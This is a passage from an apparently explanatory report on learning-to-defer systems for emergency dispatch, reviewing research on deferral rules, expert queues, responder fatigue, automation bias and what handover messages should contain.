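Researchers call this approach "learning to defer". The simplest version trains a classifier, separately estimates how often experts are right on similar cases, and defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show how this can produce a classifier that is good at cases the expert would handle anyway, rather than the ones it must decide itself.

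In their example, the cases form two groups, and the classifier can only separate answers with a straight line. No straight line can separate the answers in the larger group, but the expert is always right about those cases. A line could separate the answers in the smaller group, but a classifier trained on all the cases is fitted to both groups and probably separates neither. If the classifier and the deferral rule are trained together, the classifier can ignore the cases the expert will handle and fit the rest.

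The problem arises because the classifier is limited. With enough data and a flexible enough model, training the parts separately also leads to the best rule. Joint training should therefore matter most to a centre that runs a small model on its own computers. In the example, at least half of all cases go to the expert because there is no penalty for requesting a review, though the method allows for one.

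Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model gives a probability to each ordinary answer and to deferring, and training minimises this loss:

loss = −log p(true answer) − c × log p(defer)

Here c is 1 if the expert got the case right and 0 otherwise. Training always raises the probability of the true answer, but it raises the probability of deferring only on cases that the expert got right. The system defers when "defer" gets the highest probability. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would defer exactly when the expert was at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer.

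A service that also wants to weigh the harm from delay needs the expert's chance of being right as a number. If that chance is a, the theory says that a perfectly trained model gives "defer" a probability of a / (1 + a), so:

a = p(defer) / (1 − p(defer))

A "defer" probability of 50% corresponds to an expert who is always right. But training doesn't stop the probability from exceeding 50%, and at 60% the formula gives the expert a 150% chance of being right.

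Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, simulated an expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories of image and 20% on five others. The model's estimate of the expert's accuracy exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the 10,000 test images. When they capped the estimates at 100%, the estimates were still too high overall, with an expected calibration error of 0.076. Their alternative makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each possible answer and for whether the expert will be right, so no estimate can exceed 100%. It lowered the error to 0.030, and its accuracy was similar or better in their tests.

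Such overestimates lead a gate to defer too much. With the losses used earlier (100 for an error, 2 for a review and 3 for delay), the gate should send a call to a dispatcher who is wrong 25% of the time on that type of call only if the software's chance of error is above 30%. If the model estimates that the dispatcher is never wrong, that limit drops to 5%. The gate would then send the dispatcher calls that the software gets wrong only 10% of the time.

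### What only the responder knows

Dispatchers sometimes do better than the software because they know something that isn't in its data. A dispatcher may recognise an address as a dialysis clinic, or remember that the caller rang an hour ago. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deferral rule without access to this information generally can't match an ideal rule that has it.

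Suppose the software is right on 80% of calls of a certain type, whether or not the dispatcher recognises the address. The dispatcher recognises the address on half of these calls and is right on 95% of them, but she is right on only 55% of the rest. Her average is 75%, so if the system has no information about which addresses she recognises, its best policy is to leave every call to the software, for an accuracy of 80%. Deferring to her only on familiar addresses would raise the combined accuracy to 87.5%. More training data of the same kind can't provide this improvement. The service could instead give the software information about which addresses she recognises, or let dispatchers look through the waiting calls and claim the ones they recognise.

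Nalisnick and colleagues also point out a paradox. The more finely a responder's skill varies from case to case, the more the deferral rule has to capture about when that person is right, and a rule that captured all of it might make the responder unnecessary.

### The records a service needs

To train a gate in this way, a service needs records of each case, the responder's decision and the confirmed right answer. To measure disagreement, it also needs several responders to judge the same cases independently. The responders should decide without seeing the software's answer, because deferral can change how people judge a case.

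Even ordinary work supplies few such records. To measure a 5% error rate to within two percentage points, a centre needs about 460 cases with confirmed outcomes. Measuring 30 dispatchers separately on ten types of call would take about 137,000 cases. Pooling the dispatchers reduces this to 4,600, but then the gate can't allow for who is on shift. People may also disagree about the right answer, as the physicians in Lille did.

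Disasters widen the gap. Volunteers and staff from other regions arrive with no record in the system, and experienced dispatchers meet hazards they have never handled. Crews may also be too busy to report what they found.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that learns during use, as experts come and go and their accuracy changes. It needs feedback only on whether the chosen decision-maker was right, not on what the others would have said. But to learn about the alternatives, it sometimes picks an answer or an expert at random. At a rate of 1%, it would choose randomly in ten of every 1,000 emergency calls, which few services would accept.

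Learning may also take longer than the flood lasts. In the general case, the guaranteed limit on the average extra loss per case falls with the cube root of the number of cases, so halving that limit takes eight times as many cases.

### Responders who tire

A responder's accuracy can change during a shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If a dispatcher's error rate rose from 5% to 10% over a shift, the AI's limit for acting alone in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 15%.

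Mou and colleagues built a gate that accounts for the time and the expert's recent record. On chest X-rays, the gate raised the combined system's average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836 for general patients, and from 0.774 to 0.806 for emergency patients. These gains are probably larger than a hospital would see, because the researchers simulated the experts and exaggerated their tiredness to make the methods easier to compare. They also tested the gate by replaying the recorded answers of three real people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance.

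Most of the benefit came from learning the usual pattern of tiredness. In the simulated image test, withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. A service with good past records might therefore get much of the benefit by checking the time against the staff rota. Recent results matter more when someone departs from the usual pattern, as a dispatcher on a double shift might. The system gets those results only for the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired person, it can't detect when that person has recovered.

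The method assumes that only the person changes and the task stays the same. In a disaster, the dispatcher and the software may both become less accurate. A gate that adjusted only for the dispatcher's tiredness would then move calls to software that was also making more mistakes.

### A surge in deferred cases

Even highly accurate responders can't help the cases they don't reach in time. The table compares a normal hour with the first hour of a disaster at an imaginary centre.

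| | Normal hour | Disaster hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 120 | 300 |
| Share deferred | 20% | 40% |
| Reviews needed | 24 | 120 |
| Reviews staff can do | 30 | 30 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 90 |

In the disaster hour, cases rise 2.5-fold and the number needing review rises fivefold. Responders can review 30 cases an hour, so a case that joins the queue at the end of that hour waits three hours. If the second hour is the same, the backlog reaches 180 cases and the wait six hours. Responders could keep up only if the gate deferred no more than 10% of cases, at a time when there is reason to defer more than usual.

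The backlog of 90 cases also takes 15 hours to clear after calls return to normal, because staff have time to review only six of them an hour on top of new cases.

Even in the normal hour, some calls have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. If one dispatcher does all the reviews, and arrivals and review times vary randomly as standard queueing models assume, the average wait is eight minutes. A service that counts only the two minutes each review takes would greatly underestimate the harm from deferring.

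The longer a call must wait for review, the higher the chance of error the system should accept when acting alone. Suppose the delay loss of 3 used earlier is for a ten-minute wait, and the loss grows in proportion to time. A three-hour wait then adds 54 units of loss, and the limit on the chance of error rises from 10% to 61%. Taken literally, this limit requires the system to act on some calls it will probably get wrong, because leaving them for three hours is even worse. A limit that high means the service needs more reviewers or a better action for the system to take.

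### A threshold that depends on the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, published in October 2026, works out the best rule when experts have a queue. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, time passes in rounds, and the system either gives its own answer to each new question or sends the question to an expert. The cost of a round is:

cost = c_hold × B + c_exp × A + c_e × (1 − A) × (1 − Y)

B is the number of questions in the queue, A is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it doesn't, and Y is 1 if the machine's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first term is the penalty for waiting, the second is for a review, and the third is for a wrong answer when the system doesn't defer.

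If h is the machine's accuracy at its current level of confidence, and b is the backlog, the system should defer when:

c_e × (1 − h) > M(b), or h < 1 − M(b) / c_e

M(b) is the full cost of deferring one more question. It includes the cost of the review and the expected increase in all later costs from a longer queue. The paper proves that M(b) never falls as the backlog grows, so a longer queue can lower but never raise the accuracy threshold below which the system defers.

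The paper's main experiments set the penalty at 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The experts have a 35% chance of completing a review in each round, and the queue holds eight questions. The table applies the formula to these settings in the simplest case, where no more questions will arrive.

| Already waiting | Expected wait | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
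| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 69% |
| 4 | 13.3 rounds | 35% |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 9% |
| 8 | Queue is full | Cannot defer |

An AI whose answer has a 50% chance of being right should defer to an expert if the expert's queue is empty, but not if four questions are already waiting. If more questions are on the way, the AI should defer in the same cases or fewer, because each deferral can also delay later questions.

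The researchers compared rules that took account of the queue with rules that ignored it, using 50,000 questions drawn from medical exams. When experts had only a 20% chance of completing a review in each round, the rules that ignored the queue kept it full 41% to 56% of the time. Over the whole run, their total penalties were 8,605 and 10,060 units higher than the ideal rule's, compared with 36 for the best queue-aware rule. Per question, the excess for the rules that ignored the queue was about a fifth of the penalty for a wrong answer. When experts finished every review before the next question arrived, taking account of the queue made no difference. It also mattered much less for a model that got 95% of school maths problems right, because that model rarely needed to defer.

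A shortage of experts still does harm when the rule accounts for the queue, because shorter waits can mean more wrong answers. In a separate test on synthetic data, the researchers raised the penalty for waiting a hundredfold. The share of questions deferred fell from 49.6% to 22.9% and the average queue from 2.8 questions to 0.2, but accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.1%.

In the model, experts are always right, so it doesn't account for responders' skill. If they make mistakes too, deferring prevents fewer errors, and the limits should be even lower. The model also applies the same penalty to every round of waiting, although a stroke gets worse much faster than a sprained ankle. All the real data came from tests using maths problems and medical exam questions, with a question arriving in every round, so there was never a surge. The general result should hold for a dispatch centre, but the numerical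 thresholds won't.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) reach a similar conclusion for social media, where platforms often use fixed thresholds even though the numbers of posts and reviewers change. Their system sends a post to a reviewer only if the harm that a review could prevent outweighs the delay, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. It also decides provisionally whether to leave each post up. A dispatch centre could copy this by sending an ambulance provisionally and letting the dispatcher recall it.

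Their rule for choosing what to review next wouldn't suit emergencies. It picks the type of post with the longest queue, after adjusting for how hard that type is to review. In a storm, a dispatcher following it might go through 40 reports of fallen trees before looking at one possible cardiac arrest.

A system that follows a patient over time also has to choose when to hand over to a human. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, present a method that compares deferring now with deferring one step later, allowing for possible later deferrals. Deferring too late can cause irreversible harm, and deferring too early burdens the expert. The method assumes that an expert takes over at once. If patients had to wait 20 minutes for a responder, the system would have to predict which of them will need one in 20 minutes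 and hand them over while they still seem stable.

### When nobody answers in time

A gate needs a rule for cases that no responder has picked up. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a full queue forces the system to use the machine's answer, however doubtful it is. In a dispatch centre, this default would be dangerous if the answer was "no ambulance".

The time limit should depend on how long a review is worth waiting for. Suppose a review would lower the expected loss on a call by 6 units, and each minute of waiting adds 0.5 units. The review is worthwhile only if it comes within 12 minutes. If the queue is already three hours long, the review would come too late, so the system should act at once. A time limit is useful mainly for delays the system couldn't predict, such as a dispatcher leaving the desk.

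The table compares four things the gate can do. The first three apply when time runs out. The fourth, ranking the queue, can make that happen less often.

| Response | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Take a safe default | One action does little harm whatever the truth is | Every available action could hurt someone |
| Take the most protective action | There are enough vehicles, crews or shelters | Many cases run out of time together |
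| Pass the case to another responder | That person has time and the same information | The disaster has overwhelmed them too |
| Rank the queue by expected harm | The harm estimates are good | A serious case looks minor |

Shutting down is a safe default when a gas leak is suspected, but there may be no safe default for advice to the public. Staying indoors is sensible during a chemical leak but could be fatal in a wildfire, so a system that can't distinguish the two has no safe message to send. Doing nothing is also unsafe if the caller needs help.

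The most protective action guards against the worst plausible case, for example by sending an ambulance to anyone who might be having a heart attack. This works for an isolated call. In the surge, 90 callers are waiting and perhaps nine need an ambulance. If the centre has 12 ambulances free and sends them to the first 12 callers who run out of time, only one or two will reach someone who needs one, and none will be left for the other seven or eight patients. The service should set a safety budget for protective actions and lower it as ambulances run out.

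Transferring a case helps when one responder is busy and another is free. A neighbouring centre with the same spare capacity could take six extra reviews an hour, so it would take 15 such centres to absorb the surge. The nearest ones may be affected by the same flood and failed telephone network, while distant ones won't know the local roads. Each transfer also takes time, so the time limit should run from the original call. If it restarts with each transfer, a patient can pass between several centres without anyone helping.

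Ranking the queue can greatly shorten the wait for callers in danger, although it adds no capacity. Suppose nine of the 90 waiting callers are in danger, spread evenly through the queue, and no new cases arrive. If staff take calls in order at two minutes each, those nine wait an hour and a half on average. If the system puts all nine first, they wait about ten minutes on average, including the review itself.

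The order of reviews should depend on how fast each patient is getting worse and how long each review takes, rather than on expected harm alone. When harm grows steadily, a standard rule from queueing theory is to divide the harm from each extra minute of waiting by the expected length of the review, and take the call with the highest result first. A call where harm grows by 3 units a minute and the review takes two minutes scores 1.5, so it goes ahead of one where harm grows by 5 units a minute and the review takes ten minutes, which scores 0.5.

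The software is likely to misrank calls that it deferred because it couldn't assess them reliably. If it puts one of the nine dangerous calls last, that patient waits three hours. If new calls keep arriving faster than staff can review them, the patient may wait until the surge is over. The ranking should therefore move calls up as they wait, and a responder should regularly check a few from the bottom of the queue.

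## How responders use the signal: over-trust, under-trust and handover

The limits worked out so far treat a responder's chance of error as fixed for a given person, time and type of call. In practice, that chance also depends on what the system shows the responder. An alert, a confidence score or a note that the AI has deferred can make their judgment better or worse.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of recent experiments, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and mentions over-trust and under-trust as reasons. Few of the relevant experiments come from live emergency work. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review, found five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions, only one of them a randomised trial.

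### The Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial

The best evidence on under-trust comes from *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), which tested an AI alert on live emergency calls in Copenhagen. A dispatcher who recognises a cardiac arrest early can talk the caller through CPR while the ambulance is on its way.

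The software analyzed the audio of each call and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed the dispatcher a prominent alert or only recorded the alert. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once.

The software processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019, including 1,110 about cardiac arrests.

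| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests recognised | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Other calls correctly ruled out | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Suspected arrests that were real | 55.8% | 17.8% |

Although the software recognised more arrests, its alerts didn't significantly help dispatchers. They recognised 93.1% of arrests when they saw the alert and 90.5% when they didn't. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest either way, although the alert appeared about 20 seconds before they recognised it. They began CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of those without.

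Both recognition rates are far above 77.5% because the comparison covered only arrests that the software had flagged, and most of those were easy for people to recognise too. Even perfect compliance could therefore have added only 9.5 percentage points. The groups were also small, at 318 and 336 calls. By a standard calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from a drop of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But in 22 of the 318 calls with a visible alert, the dispatcher still didn't recognise the arrest.

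### Whether ignoring the alerts was reasonable

Cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of calls, so a false-alarm rate of 2.6% on the other calls produced more than four false alerts for every true one. To get half its alerts right while catching the same number of arrests, the software would have needed to correctly rule out about 99.4% of the other calls, instead of 97.4%.

People who receive mostly false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms, a problem known as alarm fatigue. Alarm fatigue is a plausible explanation for the Copenhagen result, but Blomberg and colleagues don't report whether dispatchers responded less as the months went by.

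An alert was even less reliable when it contradicted the dispatcher's own judgement. The trial randomised 5,242 calls with alerts, of which 4,283 were false. Dispatchers had already sent a full cardiac arrest response to all but 1,519 of the calls with false alerts. In the main comparison, dispatchers across both groups failed to recognise 54 real arrests that the software had flagged. So only about 3% of the alerts that contradicted the dispatcher were right.

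Accepting every alert would have found those 54 arrests but required 1,519 more ambulance responses, or about 28 for each arrest. That is roughly three extra responses a day, a 2.7% increase in dispatches with lights and sirens. The figure of 28 may be too high, because the count of 54 leaves out some calls, such as those forwarded from other services. The recognition rates for all 1,110 arrests imply that the software caught at least 83 that dispatchers missed, which would lower the figure to about 20.

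Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm from each mistake. With the invented losses used earlier (100 for a missed cardiac arrest and 4 for a needless ambulance), the break-even point is 25 responses per arrest. Ignoring the alerts would be slightly better at 28, and accepting them would be better at 20. The dispatchers' scepticism was therefore reasonable, even though it delayed diagnosis for some patients. A service might still want its staff to accept every alert when it has plenty of ambulances, though perhaps not during a flood.

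The main comparison couldn't settle this because Blomberg and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude false alerts from it. That makes sense for measuring how many cardiac arrests dispatchers recognised, but it means the trial's main result covers only the possible benefit of the alerts, and not harms such as distracting a dispatcher during a call about something else.

The researchers say that they should have trained dispatchers more and that the software needs to produce fewer false alerts. When dispatchers disagree with an alert, it is right 3% of the time. Training might persuade them to follow those alerts, but it can't make the alerts more accurate.

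Instead of sending an ambulance, the dispatcher could ask the caller again whether the patient is breathing normally, which would use fewer resources and might work better. If that took ten seconds, doing it for all 1,573 conflicting alerts would have taken less than four and a half hours over 16 months. The trial didn't test this, and a caller who misjudged the patient's breathing once might do so again.

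### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

Dispatchers sometimes take AI advice into account. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at two Swedish dispatch centres. The trial covered situations where one ambulance became free while several low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients and pressed a button to compare them. In half the comparisons, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest estimated risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was low.

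A decision counted as right if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved the worst or tied for worst. Dispatchers were right 68.3% of the time with the model's advice and 62.5% without it. Random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the model selected in 80.9% of cases when they could see its selection and 54.0% when they couldn't.

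The result is fragile. The trial stopped at 1,245 comparisons instead of the planned 1,500, and the difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). The researchers used a random process to estimate missing vital signs, and they warn that repeating it could make the result non-significant.

The confidence colours made almost no difference to what dispatchers did, although they were informative:

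| | High confidence (red) | Low confidence (orange) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's choice was right | 78.5% | 67.4% |
| Dispatchers followed it | 81.7% | 80.3% |

Displaying a useful uncertainty signal didn't lead dispatchers to use it. One possible reason is that they read red and orange as showing how ill the patient was, which is what those colours usually indicate.

Overriding the model also made dispatchers less accurate on average. If they had always followed it, they would have been right 72.2% of the time, 3.9 percentage points more often than they were. The whole difference comes from the 19% of cases in which they overrode the model, where its choice was right about 20 percentage points more often than theirs.

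Spangler and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the model had decided the high-confidence cases and the dispatchers the rest. The result was 71.8%, practically the same as letting the model decide everything. Even when its confidence was low, the model did better than dispatchers typically did without it. This wasn't a clean test of deferral, though, because the dispatchers had seen the model's advice in the cases they decided.

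The Swedish dispatchers may have trusted the AI more because they had asked for its help and following it didn't require an extra ambulance. In Copenhagen, the alert interrupted a call and committed two vehicles. Some Swedish staff seem to have repeated a comparison when the advice didn't appear, hoping to see it the next time. The trials differ in many other ways, so contrasting them suggests an explanation for the difference in trust but can't prove it.

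### What clinicians do when the AI defers

A deferral gate depends on people judging deferred cases at least as well as they would have without the AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 US clinicians, who decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them.

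Each clinician judged three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw the model's scores for all three conditions, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with a message that the model "defers to you". The table covers only the conditions where the model's score was wrong, plus a few with correct scores that the researchers treated the same way.

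| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw wrong scores, a clear case of automation bias. Withholding those scores recovered part of the loss, and the remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance. But the recovery came entirely from fewer unneeded treatments. When clinicians knew that the model had deferred, they missed 35% more of the needed treatments than they did with no AI, about as many as when they saw the wrong scores.

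Diagnoses followed a similar pattern. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, diagnostic accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when clinicians saw the AI's wrong scores and 64% when those scores were withheld. Clinicians missed 39% of conditions without AI and 46% after the AI deferred.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken "defers to you" to mean that the condition was absent. They had tried to prevent this by having everyone in the deferral group first confirm that a deferral meant the model might or might not believe the patient had the condition. Alternatively, the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other conditions. Dispatch software could create the same problem if it displayed "seizure: likely" beside "stroke: deferred".

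Clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work accounted for most of the extra misses. Their rate of missed treatments rose by 13 points after a deferral, compared with 2 points for those who had used such a tool. The experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

The experiment provides limited evidence about a real gate. The clinicians assessed written cases based on real patients, so nobody's health depended on their answers. The deferral mechanism was also much better than any real one, because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. It hid every wrong score, and only about 11% of the scores it hid were right. A real gate would let some confident mistakes through, and clinicians would then face both problems at once. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness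 could have caused some of the later misses.

Even so, a service shouldn't assume that its dispatchers' error rate on ordinary calls will apply to deferred ones. If a deferral message raised a dispatcher's error rate by 35%, from 5% to 6.8%, the AI's limit for acting alone in the earlier example would rise from 10% to 11.8%.

### Whether to show the model's guess

A deferral message can include the model's best guess or leave it out. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested both options on 198 people recruited online, who looked for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The researchers used only photographs on which the model had deferred, and chose them so that exactly half of its guesses were right.

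Participants were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph and 61.9% when they also saw that the model had deferred. The researchers think the message may have led people to expect a hard photograph and concentrate more. Showing the model's guess lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%.

Seeing the model's guess raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points when the guess was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong, compared with seeing only the photograph. People already tended to agree with the model on photographs it got right, so the guess rarely changed their answer. The guess influenced them more on photographs the model got wrong, especially when they felt unsure.

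These figures allow a rough estimate of when a guess is worth showing. If a is the share of deferred cases on which the guess is right, showing it helps when:

5.1 × a > 8.7 × (1 − a), or a > 63%

A gate defers the cases that are hardest for the model, so the model's guesses on those cases may well be less accurate than that. The model guessed right on 57.7% of all the photographs it deferred. The 63% applies only to this task, and people might give the guesses more weight if they knew that most were right. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their results would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. When two experts on the Serengeti photographs took the same test, both did better with the deferral message, but the other effects differed.

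The deferral message helped in the Serengeti test but came with more missed treatments in the respiratory test. The Serengeti participants had one question to answer, and the message told them only that it was hard. The clinicians had three questions, and the model deferred on some while giving scores for others. A dispatch service might therefore do better to defer the whole judgement of urgency than to leave one of several possible conditions unscored, but nobody has compared the two approaches in dispatch.

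### Suppressing poor predictions

A system can also hide a doubtful prediction without notifying the user. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation of this for emergency departments in Nashville and Boston. A second model, the auditor, estimated when the main model was likely to be wrong or uncertain, and the system hid those predictions.

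The triage task was to identify patients who would die or soon need intensive care, and the discharge task was to identify those who would return within 30 days. The table gives AUROC for separating these patients from the rest. The last column gives a range because the researchers tried three auditors.

| Task | Clinician alone | Model alone | All predictions shown | Poor predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
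| Triage, Nashville | 0.772 | 0.868 | 0.796 | 0.773–0.784 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.804 | 0.881 | 0.837 | 0.806–0.811 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.905 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.905–0.914 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.927 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.885–0.917 |

Hiding the model's predictions from clinicians helped with discharge, where clinicians were better than the model, but did harm in triage, where the model was better. In Boston, the best discharge policy was to show clinicians no predictions. A service therefore needs to compare its staff with the model on each task before deciding which predictions to hide, as it does before deciding what to defer.

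This study simulated clinicians using a set of rules. The simulated clinicians always accepted the model's warning for older patients and those with severe complaints, several medicines or many chronic conditions, and accepted one in five of its warnings for everyone else. They never changed their minds when the model rated a patient as less ill. Most importantly, they judged a case with a hidden prediction exactly as if no AI existed, which real clinicians might not do. Brown and colleagues point out that people could learn to read meaning into a missing alert, or trust every visible prediction because they assume the system has removed the bad ones.

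### Confidence scores and explanations

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that showing people a model's confidence brings their trust closer to its real accuracy, but isn't enough by itself to improve the decisions they make with it. In the paper's own experiment, adjusting calibrated confidence scores for the way people misjudge probabilities did improve decisions.

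People may also learn to correct for a misleading score if they find out how cases end. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), participants repeatedly predicted whether an AI's answer was right, using only its stated confidence. Jabbour and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can adjust their trust through experience. Dispatchers have fewer chances to learn this way because they often don't hear what happened to the patient.

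Explanations have had mixed results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of support on visual puzzles and on logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right 60% of the time in both comparisons. The table shows how often participants rejected a wrong AI answer and found the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Visual puzzles | Logic questions |
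|---|---|---|
| The AI's written explanation | 16.2% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities for each answer | 37.5% | 35.0% |

With only 20 people in each group, the differences on the visual puzzles could be due to chance. On the logic questions, explanations clearly raised overall accuracy, to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 47.0% with probabilities. But participants in every group failed to correct most of the AI's mistakes. In a separate test with 27 people, explanations of visual puzzles made participants more confident without making them more accurate.

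A logic question contains everything needed to check the explanation, so the logic result may not carry over to dispatch, even though emergency calls also consist of words. After a transcription error like the earlier "now breathing" for "not breathing", the model can write a logical explanation of why the call is minor, and a dispatcher who reads only the explanation will have no reason to doubt it.

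Cohen and colleagues also applied a simple rule to the answers they had already collected. They used the AI's top answer for visual puzzles where it had a clear lead in probability, and kept the participant's answer for the rest. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 69.5%. The Swedish dispatchers also lowered accuracy by overriding good advice, so both results support letting the AI decide alone when it is most likely to be right. Neither study tested such a rule on new cases.

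### Guided deferral

Guided deferral means handing over a case together with help in judging it. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) presents a language model that checks spinal scan reports for signs of narrowing. For each uncertain case, it gives the probability that the disorder is present and the best reason for and against that diagnosis.

In a pilot, 20 biomedical researchers who weren't spinal specialists judged the 30 most uncertain cases. Each participant answered first and saw the guidance only if their answer differed from the model's. They could then change their answer or keep it. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

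Asking people for their own answer first is a promising way to limit automation bias, because they have to look at the evidence before they see the model's answer. But the pilot can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of learning that the model's answer was different. A message reading "please check again" might have worked nearly as well. The method also can't catch cases in which the person and the model make the same mistake, because no guidance appears when their answers match. Strong and colleagues tested it on written reports with no emergency under way, and a dispatcher may not have time to answer twice.

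### Time pressure and high stakes

Time pressure can increase reliance on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with 28 participants in pathology, a measure of reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when time was short, a small but statistically significant change. Participants with more confidence in their own ability tended to rely on the AI less.

Extra time can help people notice either the AI's mistake or their own. In the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues described earlier, it helped participants reject wrong predictions. But *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which studies emergency medicine providers making time-critical decisions, describes previous experiments in which people with more time were more likely to abandon their first decision for the AI's.

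In another experiment in the same review, people under time pressure responded faster when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding than when they saw it afterwards, with similar accuracy. This counts against asking dispatchers to decide before seeing the recommendation when seconds matter. A service could ask for an independent decision first on calls that can wait a minute and show the recommendation immediately on more urgent calls, although showing it immediately risks more automation bias.

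Higher stakes don't necessarily make people more sceptical of AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more to lose took longer to decide but tended to accept more of the AI's wrong answers. This trend is not a firm finding, but it is a reason not to assume that dispatchers will catch the AI's errors just because lives are at stake.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that AI advice also made people less willing to admit that they didn't know, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. In one of the experiments, with 863 participants, raising the stakes increased "I don't know" answers by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. A dispatcher who is unsure about a call needs to be able to say so and ask a clinician, and a confident AI guess on the screen could discourage that.

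### What to put in a handover message

The table separates advice that researchers have tested from advice that is only plausible. They have not tested any of the advice in a trial of deferred emergency calls.

| Advice | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Say that the system has deferred | Helped in the photograph test by Bondi and colleagues, but clinicians missed more treatments in the test by Jabbour and colleagues |
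| Leave out a guess that is often wrong | Supported by both of those experiments |
| Add a colour for the model's confidence | Made almost no difference in the live trial by Spangler and colleagues |
| Give reasons for and against after the person answers | Supported by the small pilot by Strong and colleagues |
| Say why the system deferred | Plausible |
| Attach the recording as well as the transcript | Plausible |
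| List what the system has and hasn't done | Plausible |

For the man at the kitchen table, the message might read: "You decide the urgency. No ambulance sent. Man slumped at table, speech confused. Audio poor. Not yet asked: face, arms, time symptoms began. Caller on the line for 70 seconds." This leaves out the model's 55% estimate for an ambulance and the word "uncertain", which a tired dispatcher could take to mean "probably minor".

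Telling the dispatcher that no ambulance has been sent prevents the dangerous assumption that the software has already acted. The reason for deferring suggests what to do next, such as asking the caller to repeat the important facts if the audio was poor. The time on the line shows how long the patient has waited.

The recording matters because the summary comes from the same software that couldn't assess the call. If the software transcribes "not breathing" as "now breathing", the summary will repeat the error. Linking each important fact to the few seconds of audio it came from would let the dispatcher check it without playing the whole call, though asking the caller may be quicker.

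### Keeping responders ready to take over

In both dispatch trials, the staff already knew something about the case when the AI's advice appeared. The Copenhagen dispatchers were on the phone with the caller, and the Swedish dispatchers conferred with the nurses who had assessed the patients. A dispatcher who takes over a call from an AI may have heard none of the conversation. The trials therefore provide little evidence about how well people take over a case partway through.

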